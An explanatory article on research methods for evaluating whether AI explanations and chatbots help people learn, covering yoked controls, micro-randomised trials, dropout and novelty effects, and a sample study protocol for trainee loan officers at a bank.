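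Trainees can also learn from the test itself, because having to predict 40 decisions may lead them to look for a rule. If the same applications appear again later, trainees may also remember them. Mindlin and colleagues reused their initial cases in the final test. This doesn't bias the comparison between their two groups, since both saw the cases twice, but it could inflate the gain within each group. Using *parallel forms*, which are different tests of equal difficulty, avoids repeating cases. Half the trainees should take form A first and the other half form B. Otherwise, if everyone took form A first and form B were 4 points easier, scores would rise by 4 points even if nobody had learned anything. Parallel forms require writing and piloting twice as many questions.

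Parallel forms don't stop the first test from making people more attentive. To measure that, the bank could skip the first test for half of each group. Suppose final scores are:

| | No explanations | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No first test | 55% | 65% |
| First test | 58% | 75% |

The first test alone adds 3 points and explanations alone add 10, but together they add 20. A study that tested everyone at the start would report that explanations add 17 points, but a bank that doesn't plan to test its staff would gain only 10. Testing only half the trainees at the start would reveal this difference, but the bank would not know the starting level of the other half.

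More testing also leaves less time for learning. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues had people choose exercises for fictional characters. For each question, software decided whether to show an explanation alone, show a recommendation with an explanation, offer both only on request, or show nothing. The first experiment had 12 test questions and 21 questions with possible help. Among people who don't much enjoy demanding thinking, those whose software aimed to promote learning did better on the final test than those whose software aimed for correct decisions. The second experiment had 18 test questions and 15 with possible help, and found no significant differences in learning. The researchers suspect that they measured learning more precisely the second time but gave people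 less opportunity to learn. The first result could also have been a fluke, since the second experiment had three times as many participants.

### People who ask for more explanations

Trainees who ask a chatbot many questions will probably learn more than those who ask few, but they might have learned more anyway. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) studied 52,000 players on a chess website where anyone can have an AI system analyse a finished game. Only 29% of players analysed any of their first 50 games. Those who used the analysis seemed to improve because of it, but the average benefit disappeared once the researchers accounted for motivation. The AI system judged moves without explaining its judgments, but the same self-selection could occur with explanations. When Buçinca and colleagues offered help on request, people who enjoy demanding thinking opened it 52% of the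 time, compared with 21% for the others.

Statistical corrections like Riedl and Bogert's depend on assumptions that are hard to check. Researchers who can run an experiment have a better option, the *yoked control*. For example, one trainee asks the chatbot about job history, then loan size, then the missed payment, and a partner gets the same answers in the same order for the same length of time, without choosing them. If researchers randomly assign who chooses, keener people asking more questions can't explain a difference between choosers and partners.

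Yoked experiments are common in research on how people learn movements. In *Effect of Self-Controlled Feedback on Motor Learning*, people who controlled their feedback later remembered the movement better than their yoked partners. Yoking can also isolate the effect of testing. In *Support for learning under naturalistic conditions*, some people wrote down what they remembered from web pages, while their partners reread and retyped those exact sentences.

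Brod, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Do it yourself*, point out that ordinary yoking favours the person who chooses. Their partner may find the choices confusing and waste effort wondering about them. For example, a trainee who already understands the effect of job history would gain little from three answers about it. The advantage of choosing could then come from getting suitable answers rather than from choosing itself.

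Brod and colleagues tried to remove this bias in an experiment with 95 children aged 5 to 7, who were learning what determines how much water an object displaces. Some children made predictions before seeing each result. The others saw predictions that were supposedly from another child but actually came from a statistical model of an ideal learner. The researchers set the model's starting assumptions to be similar to each child's own beliefs, such as that heavier objects displace more water.

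Children who made predictions improved from 45% to 91%, and those who watched improved from 41% to 81%. The final scores differed significantly, but the gains of 46 and 40 points did not (*p* = 0.41), perhaps because many children were close to full marks. On a harder test with new tasks, the children who had made predictions scored 75% and the others 67%, a difference significant only in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.04). This is modest evidence that making predictions helps even when the information is the same.

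A bank could approximate this method by pairing trainees who gave similar answers on the initial test. But a yoked group uses up participants on a version of the chatbot that nobody would deploy, and if a chooser asks only one question, the partner gets only one answer.

In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues ran a similar experiment on explanations of an AI system. Their 64 students had 30 minutes to work out how a classifier used five features, labelled A to E, and could request as many sets of counterfactuals as they liked. One group could use sliders to make the counterfactuals change some features more often than others, or leave some unchanged. The software set the sliders at random for another group and left them in a neutral position for the rest.

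| | Neutral settings | Random settings | Own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, out of 10 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| "I understand how the algorithm works", from 1 to 7 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Frustration score | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Control brought no measurable benefit and made people more frustrated. Mindlin and colleagues did find an advantage for people who chose their questions. The results may differ because picking a question from a menu is much easier than deciding how much weight feature C should get. The experiment also lacked true yoking. Everyone had access to similar information, but students who chose their own settings excluded features more than twice as often as the random settings did, so the groups saw different explanations. With about 21 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

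### Random help on each application

In a *micro-randomised trial*, software repeatedly selects at random what help a person gets. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers use this method to develop health apps. One app, HeartSteps, randomly suggested a short walk, a brief movement or nothing at set times. A bank could similarly randomise whether an officer sees an explanation for each application. Motivated officers would then be no more likely than others to get explanations, and each officer would make some decisions with them and some without.

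Qian and colleagues distinguish *proximal* outcomes, which follow soon after the help, from *distal* ones, which are the long-term goal. For the bank, a proximal outcome would be whether the officer decides correctly on the current application, and a distal one whether the officer can predict the model a month later. Carry-over can hide a proximal effect. Suppose an explanation teaches an officer a rule that raises their accuracy from 60% to 70%. If the officer remembers the rule, accuracy will be 70% on later applications with or without an explanation. Comparing those applications would show no effect, even though the explanation had raised the officer's accuracy.

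To separate the two effects, Buçinca and colleagues randomised topics as well as people. In a preliminary study with 142 participants, each question depended on one topic, such as safety or a medical condition. For a block of 12 questions, the software randomly matched each topic with one type of help, so a participant might get explanations alone on safety questions and no help on questions about medical conditions. Unaided tests before and after each block measured how much people had learned about each topic. This method works only if the topics are fairly separate. In a loan model, for example, learning about job history may also teach people something about loan size.

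The researchers used a calculator for micro-randomised trials, which gave a sample size of 139, but noted that it covers only two options and they had four. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) provides a calculation for several options and right-or-wrong outcomes, which would suit a study like theirs. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) presents a way to estimate long-term effects from micro-randomised trials.

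The sepsis study used a simpler version, in which clinicians reviewed four randomly chosen cases and the software withheld AI advice on one of them at random. This takes little effort to set up, but a clinician who gets the unaided case last has already seen advice on three others. In real work, withholding useful help may also be unethical, so researchers would have to use old or invented cases.

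### When unhappy users leave

Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot after the first week. Sixty give it a 4 and forty give it a 2, so the average is 3.2. By the last week, 10 of the satisfied people and 30 of the dissatisfied ones have left. The average is now (50 × 4 + 10 × 2)/60 = 3.67, although nobody has changed their rating.

The bank could avoid this mistake by comparing the same people at both times. The 60 who stayed also averaged 3.67 in the first week, so their average didn't change. But that doesn't show what the other 40 would have thought. The final average would have been 2.6 if all 40 had given the chatbot a 1, and 4.2 if they had all given it a 5. These extremes are unlikely, but they show how much the missing ratings could change the average.

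A mixed model can use the early ratings of people who left. This works well when those ratings explain why they left, but not when they left because of something that happened after their last rating. Asking people who leave for one final rating and a reason is easy and often more useful than a statistical correction. Paying people to finish reduces dropout, but it keeps bored users in the study who would have stopped if they had been using the system for themselves.

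Excluding participants can distort results in the same way. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) compared three kinds of AI support with no support. The researchers excluded 38 people who saw only the AI's answer, 19 who also saw the concepts behind it, and 9 who could interact with those concepts. They excluded even more people from the group without AI support. Continuing with fully random assignment would have been too expensive and left the groups very unequal, so after the first 400 participants they directed the next 151 to the groups that needed more people. This filled the groups but couldn't make the remaining participants comparable. If weaker participants were more likely to fail the attention checks without help, those left in the unsupported group were unusually able, and the AI support would look less useful than it was. Researchers can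 reduce the problem by running attention checks before assigning people to groups and by also reporting results for everyone they assigned.

### Novelty and updates

People may like a chatbot at first because it is new. In the workshop proposal *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that excitement or belief in a tool can skew opinions before they settle. Effects on behaviour can fade too. De Jong likens repeated reflection prompts to security warnings, which people learn to dismiss automatically. A single-session study may therefore overestimate a prompt's effect after a month.

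A longer study solves this but is harder to run. According to Long and colleagues, researchers have to keep participants from dropping out, fix bugs while the study is running, and record enough data without invading people's privacy. They must also decide how often to question participants, since asking more often yields more data but burdens them and makes the situation less natural.

Updates are a particular problem with AI systems. Suppose all the trainees start in January, the bank updates its chatbot in their third week, and their ratings then fall. The cause could be the update or fading novelty. The bank could separate the two by having half the trainees start two weeks later. If both halves' ratings fall on the day of the update, the update probably caused the drop. If each half's ratings fall in its own third week, fading novelty is the more likely cause. This design adds two weeks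 to the study and requires enough trainees in each half to detect a drop.

The bank could also freeze the chatbot during the study, but trainees would be using an outdated version by the end, and the bank would still have to fix serious faults. It should at least record which version produced each answer. Updates can also serve as natural experiments. Riedl and Bogert used 42 major updates to the chess website this way, and concluded that AI feedback made players' strategies less varied.

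### A protocol for trainee loan officers

Suppose a large bank wants to know whether its chatbot helps trainees learn how the loan model works, and whether it matters that they can choose their questions. It could randomly divide 240 trainees into three equal groups:

- *Recommendations*: trainees see the model's recommendation and spend the remaining time reviewing earlier applications.
- *Chatbot*: they see the recommendation and can question the chatbot.
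- *Partners*: they see the recommendation and the answers that a chatbot user with a similar initial test score received, one at a time.

The partners have to start a week after the chatbot users, so half of the recommendations group should start late too. Everyone has six weekly sessions, each with 20 old applications for which the bank knows whether the customer repaid. The model is wrong on 5 of the 20. In each session, the bank randomly chooses 4 applications on which neither chatbot users nor their partners get an explanation.

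| When | What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Each turn | The question, the answer, the time spent, and whether the question repeats an earlier one | Replaying the conversation for the partner, and telling curiosity from confusion |
| Each case | The first and final decisions, whether the model was right, whether there was an explanation, and the software version | Measuring reliance separately for good and bad advice |
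| Each session | One rating of the explanations, and the reason if someone leaves | Detecting fading novelty and selective dropout |
| Once, after a random session from 1 to 5 | Predictions of the model's decisions on 10 new applications | Showing how learning develops without testing everyone every week |
| Before session 1, after session 6 and a month later | Predictions on 40 new applications, without help and under supervision | Measuring learning and how much of it lasts |

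The three long tests should be parallel forms in random order. After the final session, chatbot users and partners could also complete a questionnaire about the whole experience. The bank needs to measure both learning and reliance. In the larger experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who don't much enjoy demanding thinking learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they followed the AI system more often when it was wrong.

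If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the bank needs 60 trainees per group for about an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. Starting with 80 per group allows for a quarter of them leaving. A bank with fewer trainees should drop the partners first, since it doesn't need them to learn whether the explanations help.

The main analysis would be a mixed model with a time-by-condition term for each group. Suppose scores rise by 8 points in the recommendations group, 19 among the partners and 20 among the chatbot users. The explanations would then have added about 11 points and choosing them only about 1, so the bank could put the most useful answers in a training manual. If the partners had gained only 10 points, the chatbot would be worth keeping, because choosing the explanations would have added about 10.

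For a little more money, the bank could find out whether it needed such a long study. It could have other trainees rate a sample of the chatbot's answers one at a time, without seeing the conversations they came from, and then check whether partners who had seen highly rated answers learned more than partners with the same initial score who had seen poorly rated ones. If the ratings predicted learning well, the bank could use them to judge the next version of the chatbot.
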